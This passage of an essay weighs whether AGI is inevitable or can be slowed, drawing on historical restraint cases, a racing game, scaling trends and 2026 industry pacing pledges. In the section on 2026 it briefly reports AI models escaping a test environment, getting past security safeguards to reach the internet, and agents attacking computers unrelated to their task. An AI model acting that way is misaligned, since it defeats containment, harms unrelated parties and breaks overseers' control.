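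They also make a claim about the form AI will take, that it will replace workers and not merely assist them. A person with a better vacuum cleaner can still clean only one room at a time, whereas a manufacturer can build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. That is a good reason to expect demand for full automation, but it doesn't show that legislators cannot require a human doctor or judge to make certain decisions, the way Congress required safer boilers on steamboats.

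In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, a series of posts on the web forum LessWrong, Kulveit objected that the essay ignores how humanity's large-scale behaviour could change. He conceded that humanity is not a very coordinated agent today, but argued that it could become one, and that a civilisation that acted intentionally could choose which technologies to develop. He seems right that this is possible. It is harder to say whether governments could coordinate soon enough, which depends on how strongly they compete in the meantime.

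### Competition between groups

Lynn White had said that a new device merely opens a door. Dafoe agrees, but told 80,000 Hours that military and economic competition "forces us through". His mechanism, military-economic adaptationism, works in four steps:

1. A new technology appears, and each group can ignore it or use it however it likes.
2. One group uses it in a way that brings more wealth or military power.
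3. The other groups come under pressure. They adopt the technology too, or they lose resources to the group that did.
4. Rulers learn to anticipate this and adopt useful technologies before anyone attacks, much as an aircraft designer tests a wing in a wind tunnel and avoids the crash.

The fourth step explains why historians who study a single workshop seldom see the mechanism. Wars are rare at that scale, and the people there may talk about progress or national greatness without mentioning an enemy.

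Dafoe's main example is Japan. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from the early seventeenth century, restricted contact with foreigners, kept the samurai at the top of society and brought gunmaking under central control. Dafoe calls firearms a lost technology, which overstates it, since many domains kept matchlock guns throughout the period. But Japan's weapons did fall far behind the West's. In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived with steam warships and demanded that Japan open to trade. When the Japanese asked whether he would bring his ships again, he said he would bring more. The shogunate gave way the next year, and after about fifteen years of upheaval a new government under the emperor set out to learn Western industry as fast as it could.

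The case shows that outsiders can end a country's refusal of a technology, but also that the refusal lasted more than two centuries, helped by the sea around Japan and because no stronger power had yet cared to end it. Dafoe himself describes the choice as limited by how long the West would hold off. Competition therefore limits one country's restraint only if some capable rival does not share it. If every country able to build AGI held back, there would be no equivalent of Perry's fleet. Few countries will be able to build AGI as long as it requires scarce chips and vast data centres.

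Steamships also differ from AGI in that Perry's ships already worked and the Japanese could see them. A government racing towards AGI is acting on an advantage that it expects, and it might gain none from a system that its makers could not control.

Dafoe qualifies his argument by noting that military competition has declined a great deal in the modern era, although a warning about falling behind an adversary can still move domestic politics. Milner and Solstad's *Technological Change and the International System* supports him, arguing that leaders speed up the adoption of new technology when competition between states leaves them open to attack or coercion. But adoption can be slow even under pressure. In *Engines of power* (2023), Jeffrey Ding and Dafoe found that electricity took many decades to spread through the branches of armed forces, and that militaries relied on civilian electrical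 industry and talent to make full use of it. Competition makes the arrival of AGI more likely and pushes its design towards whatever brings power, but it is much less useful for predicting when AGI will arrive.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge applied the argument to AI in 1993, in the essay that popularised the term "technological singularity" for the point at which machines surpass human intelligence. Vinge wrote that all advances in automation bring such a competitive advantage that forbidding them "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He thought this would hold even if all the world's governments were in deadly fear of the result. Governments that feared AGI so much would hardly regard it as a prize, but pursuing it would still make sense if each feared a rival's AGI more than its own.

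In *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner called AGI by 2027 strikingly plausible. He argued that AI systems would then speed up AI research, and that the leading country could gain a decisive military advantage. He expected the US government to take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028 and urged it to keep a healthy lead over China, partly so that it would have time to work on safety.

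At the end of 2026 the rivalry is real, and the best Chinese models are only some months behind the American ones. Private companies still build the leading American models, though Aschenbrenner's dates for a government project have not yet passed. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, Axios reported. A dialogue doesn't limit anyone's research, but countries can negotiate while they compete, as the United States and the Soviet Union did over nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner's advice also assumes some control over timing, because a country can use a lead to work on safety only if it is able to slow down.

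### "If we don't build it, someone else will"

Individual companies often use the argument from competition to claim that their own restraint would change nothing, because a less careful rival would take their place. A small game shows when that reasoning holds. Developers A and B each choose to race or to slow down without knowing the other's choice. The payoffs below are invented, and A's are listed first.

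| Choices | No shared risk | Any racing costs both sides 2 | Each racer costs both sides 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| A races, B slows | 4, 1 | 2, −1 | 2, −1 |
| Both race | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | −2, −2 |

With no shared risk, A does better by racing whatever B does. Racing gets A 4 instead of 3 if B slows, and 2 instead of 1 if B races. B is in the same position, so both race and get 2, although both would get 3 if they both slowed. Trust does not help, because A would still gain by racing even if it knew for certain that B was slowing. An agreement would need a penalty for racing, and any penalty greater than 1 would be enough.

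Now suppose that racing creates a risk of disaster that lowers each side's payoff by 2 if either one races. If B races, A's best reply is still to race, which gives A 0 rather than −1, but if B slows, A's best reply is to slow, which gives A 3 rather than 2. Both slowing and both racing are now stable, and which one happens depends on what each developer expects the other to do. If A thinks B will slow with probability *p*, slowing is worth 3*p* − (1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 1 to A on average and racing is worth 2*p*, so A should slow if *p* is greater than 1/2.

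In this version, unlike the previous one, verification can remove each side's incentive to cheat. Inspectors raise *p* by showing each side that the other has slowed. This gets harder with more developers. If a company has seven rivals and each independently slows with probability 0.9, the chance that all seven slow is 0.9⁷, or about 48%.

The last column changes one assumption, so that a second racer adds to the danger instead of joining a race that is already as dangerous as it can be. If B races, A now gets −1 by slowing and −2 by racing, so A should slow whatever B does. Much of the disagreement about "someone else will" is about whether another racer adds to the danger. A company that believes its careful presence makes the race safer will join, while one that believes another competitor makes everyone hurry should stay out. Developers also disagree about the size of the risk, and in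 the middle version, one who puts the shared harm below 1 still has reason to race against a rival who has slowed.

The argument is sound only under some payoffs and beliefs. It is also a prediction about other people's choices, and each company that relies on it is the "someone else" its rivals refer to when they make the same argument.

### Smooth trends and the expectations behind them

Computing has advanced surprisingly smoothly, which one might not expect if AGI depended on such choices. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, a rate he revised in 1975 to every two years. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil traced the growth of computing power per dollar back to around 1900, through electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. In 2005 he used such curves to predict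 that machines would reach human-level intelligence by 2029, which looks much less far-fetched now than it did then.

AI researchers have found regularities of their own. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2020 that a language model's loss, a measure of its error in predicting text, falls as a power law in the computing power used for training. With *L* for loss and *C* for computing power,

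*L* ∝ *C*^(−0.05)

so ten times the computing power lowers the loss by about 11%. Dafoe calls such scaling laws his generation's version of Moore's law. He also suggests that cheap computing narrows the window in which a breakthrough can come. Before the hardware is affordable nobody can use the idea, and once it is cheap any doctoral student can stumble on it. This is the best argument there is for the timing claim.

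A scaling law describes what a developer gets for a given amount of computing power, but it does not predict that anyone will pay for that computing power. Moore's law did describe what people would do, and they worked hard to make it come true. From the 1990s until 2016, the chip industry published shared roadmaps that set out what chipmakers and their suppliers had to achieve in each part of the manufacturing process, and by when. A firm that planned for slower progress expected to lose its customers to one that had kept to the schedule. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie therefore called Moore's law a self-fulfilling prophecy.

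Chips improved because physics allowed it and because firms coordinated. Expectation alone would not have been enough. In the 1960s, governments and aircraft makers expected supersonic passenger travel and spent heavily on it, yet airliners today fly no faster than they did then. A trend that depends on coordinated investment could in principle slow if investors changed their plans, even if none of them wants to do so first.

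Shared expectations hold such efforts together. Scholars of science and technology call them sociotechnical imaginaries, which Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim define as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people think science and technology can bring about. Unlike a forecast, an imaginary includes a view of how people ought to live and who should lead them there. Once institutions adopt it, other futures become hard to take seriously. Promises also attract money, staff and political support, which make the promised technology more likely.

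In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and about 15 hours of testimony. Leach sorted short passages into themes and found three recurring beliefs: that AI has tremendous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies must lead it. William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia told senators that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle". Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearings, said of a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen."

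The quotations show that senators and executives shared a way of talking, but they are weaker evidence for Leach's further claim that the industry shaped what senators believed. Leach doesn't count how often each belief came up, and Senator Cory Booker used the genie metaphor at the first hearing, before Dally spoke at the third. Senators who doubted a pause could also still support regulation. In September 2023, Blumenthal and his Republican colleague Josh Hawley proposed requiring companies to get a licence to develop the most advanced models.

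Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, closely read two essays from autumn 2024, *The Intelligence Age* by Sam Altman of OpenAI and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and found the same four moves in both. Each writer says he is not a prophet and then prophesies, presents AGI as the next stage of human history, admits risks without letting them change the outlook, and implies that companies like his own are necessary. Altman, for instance, traces history from the Stone Age through the Industrial Age to the "Intelligence Age", and sums up decades of disputed research and investment in the words "deep learning worked".

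The reading fits Altman better than Amodei, who explicitly sets aside whether and when powerful AI will arrive and discusses what could go right if it does. Barkett acknowledges that two texts cannot show how readers responded, and that imitation or shared market pressures may explain part of the resemblance. If this kind of study fully succeeded, it would undermine the idea that AGI is coming regardless of what people believe and fund. It would not refute the forecast itself, since a prophecy that helps to fulfil itself may still come true.

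Some people welcome the trend and want to speed it up. Critics attached the term "accelerationism" to several radical thinkers, but it is now best known through "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, an online movement that the physicist Guillaume Verdon helped to start in 2022 under the pseudonym Beff Jezos. Its founders argued that the laws of thermodynamics favour forms of life and intelligence that capture more energy, and that people should therefore help technology to grow. This argument is missing a premise, because a physical tendency, even a real one, doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to help it along.

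"It will happen" and "it should happen" are separate claims, and people hold them in every combination. Vinge expected superhuman machines and feared that they might end the human race. Barnett and colleagues expect full automation and want it sooner. They argue for the two claims separately, basing the second on material abundance and medical cures that could extend billions of lives. The Cosmos Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with AI and human flourishing, accuses them of using inevitability to excuse people who choose to accelerate harmful technologies. That excuse would work only if those people's choices made no difference. Yet the Mechanize essay ends with an advertisement for software engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable". If engineers can make automation arrive sooner, their choice of whether to work on it affects when it arrives.

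## Whether AGI development can be slowed or steered

Collingridge's dilemma of control is that people know least about a technology when it is easiest to steer, and by the time they know what harm it does, firms, workers and customers have built so much around it that change is slow and expensive. Leaded petrol, for example, went on sale in the United States in 1923, and for decades refiners and carmakers designed fuels and engines around it. Evidence that it was harming children mounted in the 1970s, but the United States did not end its sale for road vehicles until 1996, and Algeria became the last country to do so in 2021.

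Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem, so he advised decision-makers to assume they would be wrong and to prefer options whose errors show up quickly and are easy to reverse. For example, an AI company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, but it cannot recall one after publishing the weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. The advice seems sound, but ignorance is only part of the difficulty. Public-health experts warned against leaded petrol in 1925 but failed to stop its sale.

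### Relinquishment and the replies to it

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, wanted people to act on such warnings before the technology existed. In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", published in *Wired* in April 2000, he worried that the products of genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics might copy themselves, and that a small group could misuse these technologies without the rare materials and large plants that nuclear weapons require. He saw relinquishment as the only realistic option, by which he meant giving up the most dangerous technologies and limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He cited the American renunciation of biological weapons as a precedent, and accepted that his proposal would need verification on an unprecedented scale.

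Ray Kurzweil replied in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that nobody can separate dangerous technologies from the rest. They develop through thousands of small, useful steps in medicine, computing and materials, so a broad ban would have to cover nearly all technical progress. He thought only a totalitarian state could enforce such a ban, and that the work would continue underground among less responsible people. But he accepted "fine-grained relinquishment", such as a ban on nanomachines that can reproduce in the wild. His objection to broad bans is strong where a state would have to watch every laboratory, but weaker where the work requires a few enormous facilities, as frontier AI does for now, because inspectors can visit a data centre without spying on the public.

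In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), the researcher Katja Grace argued that people worried about AI had dismissed slowing it down without examining the idea. She wrote that they tended to imagine a worldwide ban, decide it was impossible, and overlook many smaller options, from stricter liability to researchers declining to work on the riskiest projects. She also listed valuable technologies that people had slowed or avoided, including nuclear power, human cloning and vaccines against group A streptococcus, whose human trials American regulators blocked from the 1970s to the 2000s. These cases refute the claim that people always build whatever is useful. They are weaker evidence about a technology that rival powers badly want, because governments had no military reason to pursue something like a strep vaccine.

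### Four cases of restraint

The strength of the incentive and the ease of checking both varied a good deal in four better-documented cases.

| Case | What people held back | How long | Incentive to go ahead | Could others check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Certain gene-splicing experiments | Seven months, then strict rules for a few years | Scientific at first, soon commercial | Partly, through research funding |
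| Biological weapons | Development and stockpiling | Since 1975 in law, though the Soviet Union cheated from the start | Moderate, military | Hardly |
| Nuclear weapons | Their spread to more states | Since 1970 under treaty | Very strong, military | Mostly, through inspections |
| Human germline editing | Births from edited embryos | Since 2018, after three known births | Modest, commercial | Hardly, before a birth |

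The 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering changed how people did the research but hardly delayed its results. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues had asked scientists to postpone two kinds of experiment that joined DNA from different organisms, and researchers seem to have complied. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety rules that grew stricter with the estimated risk. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these into guidelines in 1976, but it could enforce them only through its grants, so private companies followed them voluntarily. Commercial pressure came quickly, and in 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the insulin gene, used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. The NIH relaxed its rules as the feared accidents failed to happen,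 and insulin from engineered bacteria reached patients in 1982.

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapons but provides no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth only in 1992. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the programme, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed the United States had really given up its own weapons. It had, but the Soviet side had no way to confirm this.

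Nuclear weapons offered a much greater military advantage, yet restraint worked better. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Six decades later nine do, and South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Enriching uranium takes large, specialised plants, which international inspectors can visit and count. American protection also gave allies such as West Germany and Japan less reason to build their own weapons. Inspectors missed Iraq's programme before 1991, and North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. The treaty slowed the spread of a weapon that five states already had and kept, so it is not a precedent for preventing a technology from being invented.

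In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. A third edited child was born later. Scientists condemned him, a court sent him to prison for three years, and China made such work a crime. By the end of 2025 nobody had announced another confirmed birth, although at least one American start-up, Preventive, had raised money to study embryo editing. The commercial incentive has been modest because couples can usually avoid passing on a genetic disease by testing embryos instead. He Jiankui had hidden his project within ordinary fertility treatment, so it would have been difficult to detect early.

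Four famous cases are not a fair sample. Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI governance, argued in *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people underrate restraint because successful bans, unlike failed ones, leave no technology to notice. But someone looking for examples of restraint may also overcount them by including projects that engineers abandoned because they were useless. In an earlier article on military AI, Maas concluded from nuclear history that norms and small communities of experts can slow proliferation and sometimes avert it. That seems right, though the four cases also suggest that where the military incentive is strong, restraint lasts better if others can verify it. None of the four technologies combined great military value with a huge civilian market, as AI does.

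### The attempt to slow down in 2026

The AI companies' own statements in 2026 are a more direct test. In January, Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) called the arrival of powerful AI a rite of passage, "both turbulent and inevitable". He argued that the method for building it is simple enough that if one company refused, others would build it nearly as fast, and that if all the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. He therefore thought stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was untenable. He thought development could slow slightly if democracies denied chips to authoritarian states and used the resulting lead to work on safety. That month, eWeek's *Anthropic CEO* reported that he and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind were open to slowing somewhat if Chinese firms would agree.

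By September he was calling for a slowdown without waiting for China. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers unrelated to their task, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He proposed three steps:

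1. Companies give outside evaluators lasting access similar to that of employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law would otherwise get in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

He used "pacing" to mean taking enough time to make each model safe, without halting training. He wrote that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

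Sam Altman agreed the same day and promised evaluators similar access to OpenAI. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", though *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that Anthropic was a major customer for his data centres. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya objected that Amodei's plan would concentrate technological and economic power in Anthropic. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, had similarly accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to win regulations that suited it. A company can benefit from a rule and still be right about the danger, but the objection is a good reason to have outsiders set and check the limits. Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* reported Trump's warning that tighter safety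 rules could give China an advantage.

OpenAI has sometimes delayed its own AI development. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused its frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. In September, the company again paused training of its most advanced models after one got around security safeguards to reach the internet. It then held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). These delays were responses to particular failures, and most companies would delay a product with repeated security failures.

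On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei said it was only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility. The text mentions possible future laws, but the companies agreed to police themselves. On the same day, OpenAI launched products meant to make AI more persistent and independent.

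Anthropic's delay in November was a clearer case of restraint, because Amodei said no incident had prompted it. The company put off its next model's pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text, until at least January 2027. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, also reported an experimental rule. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable. Outside evaluators have also started work at the company.

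In the essay that announced these measures, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build the technology first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes people can build it safely. Only the first reason bears on feasibility. The other two are reasons not to want a pause even if one were possible. OpenAI's leaders took much the same position that day in *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how capable superintelligence may become but calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

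Meanwhile, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra two months after holding back its predecessor, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic also had unreleased models from August, September and November, the last of them well ahead of Fable 5.2. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the error of OpenAI's models in predicting text from the company's own code had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast. If OpenAI halved the current rate, its models would still improve on this measure three and a half times as fast as before 2026.

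### How much time a slowdown can buy

The forecaster Eli Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimated how much Anthropic's measures would slow AI progress. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) reports that delaying one pre-training run by six weeks would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Research continues during the delay, so the run can presumably start from better methods. If Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants Congress to require, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and that of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians of very wide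 distributions from a model that rests on many judgements, so the comparison between the measures is more useful than the exact figures.

American companies' lead over China limits how long they can delay AGI on their own. Suppose Chinese labs are six months behind, as Hassabis estimated in January, and advance as fast as American labs would at full speed. If American labs slow to half speed, they lose half a month of their lead every month, and the Chinese labs catch up after a year. By then the frontier is six months behind where it would have been. If American labs stop completely, the Chinese labs catch up after six months, and the frontier is also six months late. However the American labs use their lead, the delay is six months, much less than the extra year or two Amodei hoped for.

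The calculation changes if Chinese labs cannot keep up that speed. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, a paper for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) estimates that the US has about nine times as much computing power as China, and that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. The lab's advantage might make its research 1.9 times as fast when the two labs' models are equally good, in which case it could slow to about 53% of full speed without falling behind.

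But Chinese labs have stayed within months of the frontier despite having far fewer chips. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China* reported that smuggled chips and rented foreign data centres explain some of this, and Parrack warns that China could also close the gap by copying American models or stealing research secrets. If copying is the main reason Chinese labs keep up, slowing American labs would leave them less to copy, and the slowdown would gain more than six months, though how much more is unclear.

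Lifland thinks that safety requires many years of slowdown and therefore an agreement with China. He proposes that the United States pause AI research first, to gain time and show that it is serious, and resume only if negotiations fail. The two governments have begun talks, but neither has announced a limit on training. After the September summit set up a dialogue and an incident hotline, Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke reported in "The AI arms race has a new front" (December 2026). China, in its account, called for AI to remain under human control.

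### Chips, algorithms and what inspectors could count

An agreement would need something that each side could check, and advanced chips are the obvious candidate because few companies can make them and large data centres are hard to hide. Chhabra (2025), representing Anthropic, told a Senate committee that access to chips and the tools to make them was the most significant controllable factor in whether China caught up.

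In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. Laws that single out models by the size of their training run, such as California's SB 53, whose threshold is 10²⁶, may therefore miss models that advance the frontier.

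A fixed threshold also weakens with time. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. If a model needs *C* operations today, an equally capable one will need about

*C* / 6ᵗ

after *t* years. A capability that takes 10²⁶ operations now would take about 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two years, one thirty-sixth as many. A regulator would have to keep lowering the threshold, and would eventually catch many smaller developers doing harmless work.

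Chips still matter, because researchers need them to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms, and so do the AI systems that now do part of the research. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), Whitfill, Snodin and Becker model this link by assuming that algorithmic progress depends on spending on compute. In their model, growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete is proportional to growth in compute, so slower growth in chips means slower progress from both hardware and algorithms. The model assumes away the scenario that worries Amodei most, a runaway in which software improves itself without more hardware. Although algorithms account for a larger share of past gains, they are harder to control than data centres, because a researcher can memorise a new method and take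 it to a rival.

These points favour limiting all the computing power a company uses for research, rather than any single training run. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job their chips run and publish the share of computing power that goes to making models more capable. In their example, pacing cuts that share from 66% to 20%, with about half of the computing power serving customers. They concede that their basic method would fail against companies determined to cheat, but think further auditing could limit the error to about 6%.

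Someone would still have to decide which research counts, and evaluators would need to see the evidence. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, ran into that problem when it studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* states its main conclusions openly, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.
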